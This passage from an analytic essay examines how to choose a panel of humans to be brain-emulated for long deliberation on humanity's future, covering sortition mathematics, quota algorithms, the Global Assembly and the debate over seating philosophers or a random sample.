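(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A random panel of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity, or 80 million people. The Indian state of Bihar is larger than that, but 19 per cent of such panels would still include no one from there.

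To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of a group, a project needs about 3/*p* randomly chosen people, where *p* is the group's share of humanity. That is 300 people for a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity, and 3,000 for one that makes up 0.1 per cent, or about eight million people. Scanning 3,000 people at $10 billion each would cost $30 trillion.

| Panel size | Margin of error on an even split | Chance of missing a group of 80 million | Chance of missing a group of 8 million |
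|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 10 points | 37% | 90% |
| 370 | 5 points | 2% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 2 points | almost zero | 5% |

The problem is worse when there are many small groups. If humanity consisted of 100 groups of equal size, a random panel of 100 would miss 37 of them on average, and a panel would need about 750 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including them all. Quotas can secure seats for chosen groups, but 100 seats can't cover every group that might want one.

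People also belong to several groups at once. Spada and Peixoto imagine dividing a population into five equal groups by each of four characteristics, such as age and income, and into two by gender. Including one person from every combination requires at least 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 people. If one characteristic includes a minority of 1 per cent, 100 replaces one of the fives, and the minimum rises to 25,000. Few people would insist on covering every combination, but the project shouldn't claim that 100 people cover them all.

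*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) considers a different remedy for permanent assemblies that regularly replace their members. A group too small to be owed a seat on every panel could have one on some panels. An emulation project could run a series of panels too, but ten panels of 100 different people would need as many scans as one panel of 1,000. The remedy is also less useful for irreversible decisions, because a group first seated on the seventh panel has no say in what the first six made permanent.

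### Matching humanity on many questions

The panel will face many questions and should resemble humanity on all of them. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, measure the resemblance with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Imagine two distributions as heaps of earth along a line. The distance between them is the least work it takes to turn one heap into the other, where work means the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves:

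*W* = min Σ *γ*(*x*, *y*) × |*x* − *y*|

Here *γ*(*x*, *y*) is the share of the earth that moves from *x* to *y*, and the minimum is over all ways of turning one heap into the other.

For example, suppose people rate from 0 to 1 how much the interests of artificial minds should count. Half of humanity says 0.2 and half says 0.8, but on the panel of 100, 60 people say 0.2 and 40 say 0.8. To match humanity, a tenth of the panel would have to move by 0.6, so the distance is 0.06. If all 100 panellists said 0.5 instead, their average would match humanity's, but the distance would be 0.3 because each panellist would have to move by 0.3.

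Brustle and colleagues call a panel *ε*-representative of a feature if this distance is at most *ε*. A feature can be anything with a score from 0 to 1, such as an opinion or a person's age. For a random panel to be *ε*-representative of *ℓ* features at once, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough for its size to be of order

(1/*ε*²)(log *ℓ* + log(1/*δ*))

"Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The formula doesn't include the size of the population. The number of features appears only inside a logarithm, because the chance of a large error on any one feature falls exponentially as the panel grows. The chance of a large error on at least one of *ℓ* features is at most *ℓ* times as high, and a modest increase in panel size offsets that increase.

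If only averages matter, Hoeffding's inequality gives the panel size needed. A panel of *k* people will be within *ε* of humanity's average on all *ℓ* questions, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if *k* is at least ln(2*ℓ*/*δ*)/(2*ε*²). With 95 per cent probability, a panel of 100 will be within 17 points on every one of ten questions, and within 23 points on every one of 1,000. To be within 5 points on all ten, the project would need about 1,200 people. These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error on any single question would be much smaller.

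### Choosing a policy

Dividing a resource is harder than answering separate questions. Suppose the panel must decide what share of the reachable star systems should go to human settlement, artificial minds, wilderness and other uses. Brustle and colleagues study this kind of task as participatory budgeting, in which a group divides a budget among projects. They assume that each person's dissatisfaction changes gradually as the division changes.

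There are infinitely many possible divisions, and the panel might pick one that happens to suit its own members but hardly anyone else. To rule this out, the panel has to match humanity's opinion of every division it could choose. The proof lays a grid over the possible divisions and treats people's opinion of each grid point as a separate feature. Divisions between grid points take care of themselves, since opinions change gradually. With ten levels for each use, the grid has up to 1,000 points for three uses and up to ten billion for ten. In general, for *d* issues it has about (1/*ε*)<sup>*d*</sup> points. The logarithm of that number is *d* log(1/*ε*), so a sufficient panel size is of order

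(1/*ε*²) × *d* × log(1/*ε*)

The number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues. With a panel of 100 and ten uses, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the panel's average opinion of every division on the grid is within 37 points of humanity's average.

A better decision method would not allow a much smaller panel. Brustle and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a panel of order *d*/*ε*². In their proof, they consider a population in which the projects come in pairs, one slightly more popular than the other, and the budget covers half of them. Each person cares about only one project. The panel must identify the more popular project in each pair, and it takes many people to detect a small lead. Since people who care about one pair provide no information about the others, ten pairs require about ten times as many people as one.

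The positive result also assumes that the panel chooses a division that is best, or nearly best, for its own members. If the panel deferred to its three most persuasive members, even a perfect lottery would guarantee nothing about the outcome. The theorem treats people's opinions as fixed, but panellists who talk for 1,000 years will influence one another's opinions.

A panel of 100 is better at avoiding disasters than at finding the best policy. In another model from the same paper, people and policies are points on a map, and everyone wants the policy closest to them. A panel of 100 has at most a 0.3 per cent chance of picking a policy more than three times as far from the overall best policy as people are on average. For a jury of 12, the bound is 49 per cent. The guarantee is weak if people are polarised, because their average distance from the best policy is then large, and three times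 that distance might include every policy on the map.

Guarantees like these can greatly overstate how many people are needed. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, use a similar map with a fixed list of options. With ten options, the constants in their proof give a panel size of about 12,000 people to keep the expected total distance within 10 per cent of the lowest possible. But when they drew panels of up to 40 people from American and Austrian survey data, the average result quickly approached the best possible as the panels grew.

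Some individual panels did badly, though. In the American data, about 8 per cent of people had identical characteristics, and random panels sometimes included too few of them. A project that runs only one panel might get a bad one, even if panels do well on average. Caragiannis and colleagues also measured distance by demographic characteristics such as sex and education, so their results may not carry over to moral disagreements.

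The panel might instead produce a charter of, say, ten principles. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne 2026) studies how many randomly drawn voters it takes to find a list that leaves no large group out. For a list of ten, if a tenth of the population shares support for some principle, at least one of those people must approve of something on the list. Ignoring logarithms and constants, a list of *s* items can require *s*³ voters in hard cases, and *s*⁴ are always enough. For ten principles, that is between 1,000 and 10,000 voters. The number is high partly because the room for error is less than one percentage point, the gap between a tenth and an eleventh of the population. Kehne found that fewer voters were enough with preferences from real participatory budgeting.

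### When there is a right answer

Population size matters in some models. *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (Revel, Lin and Halpern, 2021) considers a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. Each person has some chance of getting it right, and only the most competent people vote. If those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best number of voters is between 17 and 50 per cent of the population, or 1.4 to 4 billion people. The model has no penalty for adding voters, and a larger population has more people competent enough to improve the result.

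The best number of deliberators can be far larger than a sufficient number. If 101 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Billions more voters could add only about two percentage points. If each person has a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more people like them will lower that figure. When most people share a moral error, as most societies once did about slavery, a larger random panel is more likely to repeat it.

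Revel and colleagues also discuss formulas for the size of parliaments. In 1972 the political scientist Rein Taagepera proposed the cube root of the population, which for humanity would be 2,000. He reasoned that members should divide their time equally between talking to constituents and talking to each other. A later paper found a flaw in the derivation and argued that the size should be on the order of the square root, or about 89,000. Neither formula is much help with emulated panellists, who would have almost no contact with constituents.

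### The effective number of deliberators

A panel of 100 may be worth far fewer than 100 people if some members count for more than others or if their views go together. The effective number of deliberators is the number of equally weighted, independent people whose pooled views would be as reliable as those of the actual panel. If each member has a weight *w* in the result, and the weights add up to 1, then

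effective number = 1/Σ*w*²

With equal weights, this gives 100. If one panellist has half the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally, it gives about 4.

Weighting votes to correct for refusals also reduces the effective number of panellists. Suppose the project drew 91 panellists from a group that volunteers readily and 9 from an equally large group that is reluctant, then gave each group half of the voting power. The effective number would fall from 100 to about 33, and the margin of error would rise from 10 points to 17. This is another reason to adjust people's chances of selection instead of their votes.

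Correlated views reduce the effective number as well. Suppose *m* members have equal weights and the correlation between any two members' views is *ρ*. The variance of their average is then 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if they were independent, so

effective number = *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between members' views, *ρ*, is only 0.05, a panel of 100 is worth about 17 independent people. Adding members hardly helps, because a panel of any size is worth at most 1/*ρ* people, which here is 20. A panel drawn from a single country is much worse. Country accounts for 31 per cent of the variation in views on sexuality, so the correlation between two compatriots on that subject is 0.31, and 100 of them are worth about three people drawn from the whole world. Copies of one template are the extreme case. Their correlation starts close to 1, so 900 of them would count as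 little more than one person.

### Why inclusion is not influence

A minority that makes up 1 per cent of humanity might get one seat out of 100 and then lose every vote by 99 to 1. With an equal share of 1,000 years of deliberation, its member could spend ten years trying to persuade the others, but they could still ignore her. Mansbridge argues that a group needs several representatives, but a random panel of 100 has only a 26 per cent chance of including two or more people from such a minority. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a panel of about 470.

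Brustle and colleagues have a theorem about fairness to groups, based on an idea called the core. A division of a budget is in the core if no group, given a share of the budget equal to its share of the population, could use that share to get something all its members would prefer. If the panel's choice passes this test among its own members, and the panel is large enough, the choice will probably come close to passing it for the whole population.

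However, "close" allows for an error of *ε*, so a group smaller than *ε* of the population gets no guarantee. To protect a group of 1 per cent, *ε* would have to be below 0.01, so 1/*ε*² alone would exceed 10,000. Even a panel that large could only guarantee the group something like a fair share of whatever there is to divide, which wouldn't help on a yes-or-no question such as whether to create artificial minds at all.

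## Drawing the panel by lottery with quotas

Since most people would refuse to be scanned, the project would have to draw its panel from volunteers, as citizens' assemblies do. An assembly's organisers set quotas, such as 49 to 51 women on a panel of 100, and a computer program randomly draws a panel that meets all of them.

The draw is easy when the quotas cover a single set of groups that don't overlap, such as four age groups. The organisers give each age group its share of the seats and fill them by lot from the volunteers of that age. The draw gets harder when they also want quotas for religion, schooling and region, because each person they pick counts towards several quotas.

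### How two quotas can decide a seat

Suppose a project wants a panel of five, with exactly three people from Asia and exactly three who pray every day. It has 20 volunteers, and the farmer from Bihar is the only one who both comes from Asia and prays every day.

| Volunteers | Number in pool | Seats on every valid panel | Chance of a seat for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, prays daily (the farmer) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
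| Asian, doesn't pray daily | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Not Asian, prays daily | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Not Asian, doesn't pray daily | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The quotas add up to six places on a panel of five, so at least one panellist must count towards both. Only the farmer does, so she is on every valid panel. The other four seats must go to two more Asians and two more people who pray. That leaves no seat for the five volunteers in the last row, although neither quota excludes them. Without quotas, every volunteer would have had a 25 per cent chance of being chosen.

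No way of drawing lots can change this, but the project could recruit more volunteers like the farmer or loosen a quota. If it accepted either two or three Asians, for instance, it could form a panel without her.

*Maximally Random Sortition* compares selection methods on 47 lotteries from real assemblies. In at least half of them, one or more volunteers were certain or almost certain of a seat, even when every valid panel was equally likely.

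### Raising the lowest chance

More than one panel can usually meet the quotas, and older programs chose among the possible panels badly. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used a greedy method that filled the seats one by one. At each step it picked at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

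*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced a replacement called leximin. It makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on.

There are usually too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the valid panel that would most improve the lottery, typically one containing people whose chances are still low, and works out the lottery again. It repeats this until no other panel would help, which means the lottery is the fairest possible, and then draws one panel from it.

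Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4 per cent. The greedy method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less, whereas leximin gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. In nine of the ten assemblies, the greedy method left someone with almost no chance. The lowest chance under leximin was between 26 and 65 per cent of an equal chance. In the median assembly, 46 per cent of the pool had a lower chance under the greedy method than anyone had under leximin.

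By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used leximin for more than 40 panels. But leximin equalises the chances of selection among volunteers, not among everyone invited. A project that wanted to correct for unequal willingness to be scanned would have to favour volunteers from reluctant groups.

### Seats for people who think alike

Quotas protect only the groups organisers name. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) try to protect every group without naming any. They place people in a space where distance measures how badly one person would represent another. For the emulated panel, the distance could depend on how differently two people answer questions about family, God and artificial minds.

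They then apply the core, the fairness test that Brustle and colleagues use for budgets, to seats. Let *n* be the population, *k* the number of seats and *S* any group of people. The group is entitled to

(|*S*|/*n*) × *k* seats

where |*S*| is the number of people in it. A panel is in the core if no group could take the number of seats it is entitled to, fill them as it liked, and leave every one of its members closer to their representatives than they are now. With 100 seats, 80 million like-minded people could claim one seat and 800 million could claim ten. A person's closeness to the panel can mean the distance to the nearest panellist, or to the second or third nearest if one kindred spirit isn't enough.

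An earlier method called greedy capture finds panels that come close to passing this test. It grows a ball around every person, all at the same speed. As soon as a ball contains *n*/*k* people, here 80 million, the person at its centre gets a seat and those 80 million drop out of the count. The balls keep growing until everyone belongs to a seated person's ball. People with unusual views are captured later, in larger balls, because they have fewer near neighbours.

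This method always seats the people at the centres, so it isn't a lottery. Ebadian and Micha therefore spread the chance of each seat over the people in the ball, so that everyone in a population of *n* has the same overall probability, *k*/*n*, of joining a panel of *k*. Every possible panel still contains at least one person from each ball. If humanity consisted of 100 equal groups, each close-knit and far from the rest, a panel of 100 would include someone from every group, which a simple random draw would almost never achieve.

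The guarantee is approximate. A group might still prefer other representatives, but those could not be more than six times closer for every member. Ebadian and Micha also prove that no lottery that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a factor below two. In tests on two demographic data sets, simple random selection often failed badly when people formed tight clusters and wanted only a few panellists near them, but it did well when people were spread out.

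The method assumes that anyone drawn will serve, so a scanning project would have to adapt it to volunteers. The project would also have to define the distance between people. If religion counted for little in that formula, a devout minority could be scattered among groups of people with similar incomes and ages, and the method's guarantee would not ensure that its faith was represented.

### The most random valid panel

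Two lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance of being picked and still produce very different panels. In the example of the farmer there are 360 valid panels, but a program could give everyone the chances in the table by drawing from only 13 of them. Then 27 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine Asians who don't pray daily would never sit together. Leximin similarly relies on a short list of panels, and nobody deliberately chooses which combinations the list leaves out.

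*Maximally Random Sortition* proposes making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Organisers could do this by drawing people at random and redrawing until a panel met the quotas, but that would take far too long. The paper presents a program that gets the same result faster by counting the ways of completing a partial panel. The program worked on 78 of 86 real lotteries and failed on some with unusually many quotas.

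The resulting panels were more diverse in ways that the quotas didn't require. Across 39 lotteries, they contained about 11 per cent more distinct combinations of characteristics than leximin's panels, such as young rural graduates or older city dwellers with little schooling. The researchers also left out one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked how often the panels met them by luck. In many cases no panel on leximin's short list did, so the chance of meeting them was zero.

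But the lowest individual chances of selection averaged only 3.4 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under leximin. A second version of the program keeps each person's chance the same as under leximin and otherwise makes the draw as random as possible. It recovered nearly all of the extra diversity, but could handle only 48 of the 86 lotteries within the time limit. If it ran successfully, it would probably be the best of these methods for a panel of 100 that will sit only once.

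### Losing and replacing panellists

A panel that meets every quota when it is drawn may no longer meet them after members drop out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little schooling or insecure housing left at higher rates. Organisers often keep alternates ready, but they have to choose them before they know who will leave. Assos and colleagues estimate each panellist's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average.

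Their method assumes that people drop out independently, but emulations might fail together. If brains preserved far from the main laboratory scanned badly, the project could lose most of its panellists from several poor countries at once. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* offers a method for choosing a panel that should stay balanced even if dropouts are linked and the estimated risks are somewhat wrong.

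This protection conflicts with giving volunteers equal chances of selection, because the safest panel may need particular people. In tests on data from six Australian assemblies, the researchers gradually allowed chances to become more unequal, until some volunteers could be certain of a seat and others certain of exclusion. The worst departure from a quota shrank by an amount equal to 30 to 80 per cent of that quota. Preparing for larger errors in the estimates than occurred usually did more harm than preparing for smaller ones.

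An alternate for an ordinary assembly loses a weekend at most. The project could scan its alternates at the start so that they could follow the debate, but scanning would kill them, and some would never get a seat. If it scanned them only when needed, a replacement who joined in year 300 would have missed three centuries of argument.

The project could also replace the whole panel from time to time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* gives the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two seats, the next largest gets one, and the two smallest take turns with the last seat.

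Doing this fairly for many groups at once is difficult. If each panel must be proportional, and all the panels so far must also be proportional when combined, the known guarantee weakens roughly fourfold with each extra panel. After ten panels it is about a million times weaker and practically worthless, although real panels might do much better. If only the combined panels must be proportional, the guarantee stays roughly constant, but any single panel could be lopsided.

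### Who chooses the strata

A panel can meet all its quotas and still leave out a large group. Suppose the quotas are 50 women and 45 people from the countryside. A panel whose 45 rural members were all men would meet both quotas but have no seat for a rural woman like the farmer.

Quotas for combinations would prevent this, but 100 seats can't cover the 1,250 combinations that just five characteristics can produce. According to Spada and Peixoto, recruitment firms often advise organisers to cross only two or three characteristics and balance the others loosely. Crossing sex with five age categories and five education categories makes 50 combinations, which would fit on a panel of 100. Other characteristics, including religion and views on artificial minds, would then have weaker protection.

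Someone has to decide which characteristics receive the strong protection, and Spada and Peixoto warn that an assembly loses legitimacy if its organisers can't justify their choice. The choice could even determine the panel's verdict. If the project reserved a third of the seats for people undecided about artificial minds, when only a tenth of humanity is undecided, persuasive speakers would have far more people to win over. An ordinary citizens' assembly could choose the quotas instead of the project's staff, but someone would first have to choose that assembly's quotas.

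### False answers

Organisers mostly rely on what volunteers say about themselves, and quotas give people a reason to lie. In the example, suppose one of the nine Asians who don't pray daily claims that he does. He now appears to be in the same rare category as the farmer. Under leximin, his chance of a seat rises from 22 to 88 per cent. If every valid panel is equally likely, it rises to 63 per cent.

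*Maximally Random Sortition* reports that this difference holds more generally. Under leximin, liars can in the worst case raise their chances of selection from almost zero to near certainty as the pool grows. Under certain assumptions, making all valid panels equally likely limits the gain as much as any method can. Some gain remains because any method that meets the quotas must favour people who appear to be rare.

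No document can confirm whether a volunteer thinks software can feel pain, the way a passport confirms her age. Someone who was prepared to die to fill space with artificial minds might well pose as a sceptic, though most people wouldn't lie to get a fatal scan. A movement with a few hundred such members could take most of the sceptics' seats. Interviews with relatives, or old letters and posts, might expose some of them. If the project discovered the lie only by questioning the emulation, the scan would already have killed the volunteer.

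The public would also need to know that the operators had not rigged the draw. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan et al., 2021) suggests that organisers fix a list of valid panels in advance and pick one by a simple lottery that everyone can watch. Three draws of numbered balls, for example, would be enough to choose among 1,000 panels. People could then check that the draw was fair, though they would still have to trust the pool and the quotas.

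### The Global Assembly

The Global Assembly of 2021 chose 100 people by worldwide lottery to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers could not write to a random sample of humanity because no register of everyone exists, and national census databases tend to miss refugees, nomads and homeless people, according to Participedia.

On 24 June 2021 the organisers instead drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA database of population density to give crowded areas a higher chance. They then recruited a community organisation as close as possible to each point, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. These local hosts found candidates by knocking on doors and approaching people in the street (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The organisers formed a panel from this pool, balanced by age, gender, education and views on climate change. It deliberated online for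 68 hours over 12 weeks, and 98 of the 100 members stayed to the end.

Drawing places by lottery before drawing people can in theory give everyone an equal chance. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this in Germany, where each municipality keeps its own population register. Its method lets organisers send 20,000 invitations to no more than 80 municipalities at a time and still give every resident the same chance of receiving one. This works because organisers draw names at random from each register. The Global Assembly's hosts had no such lists, so a person's chance depended on which streets the hosts walked and who opened the door. Equality by Lot's *The Core Assembly* (2021) therefore calls the process a mixture of "allotment and co-optation".

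*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, the independent evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), found further problems. Some members had poor internet access or lived in war zones, and the use of English as the common language put others at a disadvantage. Some thought their task was to learn, not to deliberate. The proceedings contained few serious challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability, even though the members came from diverse backgrounds and the organisers had selected them for a balance of views on climate change. This may be the most worrying result for the emulated panel, since it shows that a worldwide lottery can produce a varied group without an equally varied debate.

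A successor met in 2026 to discuss food and climate change. It had 105 members from more than 60 countries, though the early plan was for 300, according to Democracy Without Borders. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* says that the organisers again drew points from a NASA database, this time in September 2025, and aimed to give everyone a near-equal chance within maximum quotas. They also adjusted the draw to slightly over-represent regions threatened by climate change, as Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports. Local partners then found candidates, and the assembly was scheduled to meet online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March. A scanning project would need partners in just as many places, and they would have to ask candidates to give up their lives, whereas the assembly asked for 42 hours.

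## Choosing by lottery or choosing the wisest

A fair lottery would give the farmer from Bihar the same chance of a seat as a professor of moral philosophy. Some people would rather seat the professor, because the panel will spend 1,000 years reasoning about values and its mistakes could be permanent.

The question came up in a 2025 exchange on LessWrong. Wyeth, a computer science PhD student at the University of Waterloo, had argued in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that the best way to get a powerful mind that shares a person's values is to emulate that person. In the discussion after it, *A world of competing human emulations*, Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, asked whether such a plan should depend on a disputed view about ethics. Wyeth answered that, at worst, the project would have to select the first few batches of people for philosophical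 competence so that they didn't lock in a mistake.

Dai agreed that this would ease his main fear, that uploads might waste the resources of whole galaxies or do terrible things with them. But he expected many people to oppose it because the candidates' views would not be representative of humanity or of the objectors. For example, he said philosophical competence is highly correlated with atheism, or causes it, so atheists would be heavily over-represented.

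Neither Wyeth nor Dai defended a lottery. Wyeth wants to upload more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. He said that if he went early, he would probably upload a lot of rationalists (roughly, people from the LessWrong community) in the second batch. Dai thought uploading carefully selected people was "somewhat ok" but a lot scarier than his own plan, which is to pause AI until people understand how to do philosophy reliably. He worried that power would corrupt the uploads, or that reflection might lead people towards selfish values.

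Surveys support Dai's example. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, about 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19 per cent theism. Worldwide, about three-quarters of people have a religion, according to the Pew Research Center.

Whether a panel of philosophers would be biased on religion depends on whether competence causes atheism or merely goes with it. If careful thought leads people away from religion, the rest of humanity would also lose its faith over 1,000 years of reflection, and the philosophers would start closer to humanity's eventual verdict than a representative panel would. If secular people are just more likely to become philosophers, the panel would be biased. An earlier PhilPapers survey found that about 70 per cent of philosophers of religion were theists, but this doesn't help much to settle the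 question, since many of them probably chose the subject because they already believed.

### The case for the wisest

The argument for choosing the wisest has three premises:

1. Some people reason better about values than others.
2. A project can identify them.
3. Their verdict deserves more weight than other people's.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund divides the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know, into similar steps, but he starts one step earlier, with the claim that political questions have correct answers.

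Two well-known results seem to suggest that 100 good reasoners might not make a better panel than 100 ordinary ones.

### What the jury theorem favours

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of *n* voters independently has a chance *p* of choosing it. If *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

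Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

where the sum runs over every majority, from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways of picking *i* voters out of *n*. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time are all right with probability 0.216, and exactly two of them are right with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for 101 such voters.

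Supporters of democracy like this theorem because it shows how a crowd can outdo a few sages. Five people who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach only 94 per cent as a group. But the emulation project doesn't have to choose between a crowd and a few sages, because scanning a sage costs the same as scanning anyone else. It can have 100 sages as easily as 100 ordinary people, and the theorem implies that, of two groups of equal size, the one with more accurate voters is more likely to be right.

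The philosophers' advantage can disappear if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each philosopher is right on 70 per cent of moral questions, and each person drawn by lot on 60 per cent. On a fifth of the questions, the philosophers' shared training misleads them, and each has only a 20 per cent chance of being right. On the rest, each has an 82.5 per cent chance. A majority of 101 philosophers would be right on about 80 per cent of questions, because it would nearly always be wrong on the misleading fifth and right on the rest. A majority of 101 people drawn by lot would be right on about 98 per cent if their errors were independent.

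This example makes the lottery look better than it is, since ordinary people have shared blind spots too. If something misled most of humanity on a quarter of the questions, a lottery panel couldn't get more than about 75 per cent of them right. History doesn't clearly favour either group. Most people in ancient Greece accepted slavery, and so did Aristotle, who wrote a defence of it.

### Whether diversity beats ability

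The conservative writer William F. Buckley said he would rather be governed by the first 400 people in the Boston telephone directory than by the Harvard faculty. *Great minds think different* uses this quip to illustrate the value of cognitive diversity. Hong and Page (2004) seemed to give the idea a mathematical basis in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

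They simulated simple programs searching a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each program has a rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. With the rule (1, 4, 11), for example, the program checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same four steps ahead of its current position, then 11, and repeats the cycle until none of the three checks finds a higher value. In a group, the programs take turns. When one gets stuck, the next starts from that point, and the search ends when none of them can find a higher value.

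Hong and Page compared the ten programs that did best alone with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best performers averaged 92.56 as a group, and the random programs averaged 94.53. The best performers tended to have similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. With groups of 20, the random programs still did better, but their lead fell from about two points to one. Choosing at random also sacrificed little individual ability, since in one typical run the best program scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

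Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of programs will beat an equally large group of the best performers. The proof assumes that no program makes a solution worse, that none can always find the best solution, that some program can improve any solution short of the best, and that there is a single best program.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore made this result central to her defence of democracy. In a passage quoted in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023), she argues that nobody can predict which problems a society will face over the medium to long term. Since the society can't know whose way of thinking it will need, she concludes that it does best to include everyone on equal terms. Where that isn't feasible, her argument supports choosing representatives at random rather than electing them. This reasoning fits the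 panel well, since nobody knows what questions it will face in year 600.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem is wrong as stated and, once corrected, trivial. In her example, each face of a die stands for one of six programs, and number 1 is the best. Rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six programs. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 programs will produce 50 copies of number 1, which get stuck wherever a single copy would. The theorem therefore compares the full set of programs with a single program. Thompson pointed out that an employer could apply it only by cloning job applicants. A scanning project could run 50 copies of one philosopher, but unlike the programs, they could divide up the work.

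Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness was responsible for Hong and Page's result. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity still explained it, and that her argument showed the need for a better measure of diversity.

Romaniega adds that replacing a few of the assumptions with others at least as plausible produces the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. He doesn't claim that his version tells us anything about society either. He also points out that every program in the model ranks the solutions in the same way, an assumption that matters more for a panel on values. When one program finds a better solution, all the others agree that it is better. If the farmer and a philosopher disagree about whether a galaxy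 full of artificial minds is better than an empty one, neither will see the other's choice as an improvement, so they can't help each other when they get stuck.

Another problem is that the best performers in the simulation weren't experts. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues split the ring in half and found that a program's score on one half explained only 1 per cent of the variation in scores on the other, so the winners had mostly been lucky. When they made the values of neighbouring points more alike, programs that did well on one half also did well on the other. On most of these smoother rings, the best performers beat the random group. Changing other settings, such as how the group deliberates, could put the random group ahead again.

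*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of the original work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models can't reliably show when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that diversity has mattered more in studies where people estimate a quantity, and ability more in studies where they solve hard technical problems. Moral questions don't clearly fit either category. The models give us reason to avoid choosing 100 sages who all think alike, but little reason to expect people drawn by lot to do better than a varied group of good reasoners.

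### Whether anyone can identify the wise

Holman and colleagues treat repeated success as the minimum evidence of expertise. They cite a test in which Robert Hodgson secretly gave judges at a California wine competition the same wine several times. Only about a tenth of the judges rated it consistently, and judges who were consistent one year were no more likely than the others to be consistent the next.

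Hodgson could tell when the judges were inconsistent because he knew which glasses held the same wine. But examiners can't check a candidate's views on artificial minds against a known answer, so they would have to rely on indirect signs, such as training, good conduct or a consistent way of thinking.

Training in ethics doesn't seem to improve conduct much. In 2009 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reported that fairly obscure modern ethics books, borrowed mostly by professors and advanced students, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. In 2014 he and Joshua Rust published a survey of professors in five American states. Sixty per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists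 had eaten it at their last evening meal, not clearly fewer than the 45 per cent of non-philosophers who had. A later study of 417 professors in German-speaking countries also found, for the most part, that ethicists behave no better than other academics, although they did report eating less meat.

The meat figures could also support choosing ethicists. The ethicists were three times as likely as the non-philosophers to condemn eating meat, and much of the panel's purpose is to see what is wrong with common practices. Their failure to act on their views would matter less if they only had to reach a verdict. But panellists would also have power, and Dai's worry about corruption is about how they would behave.

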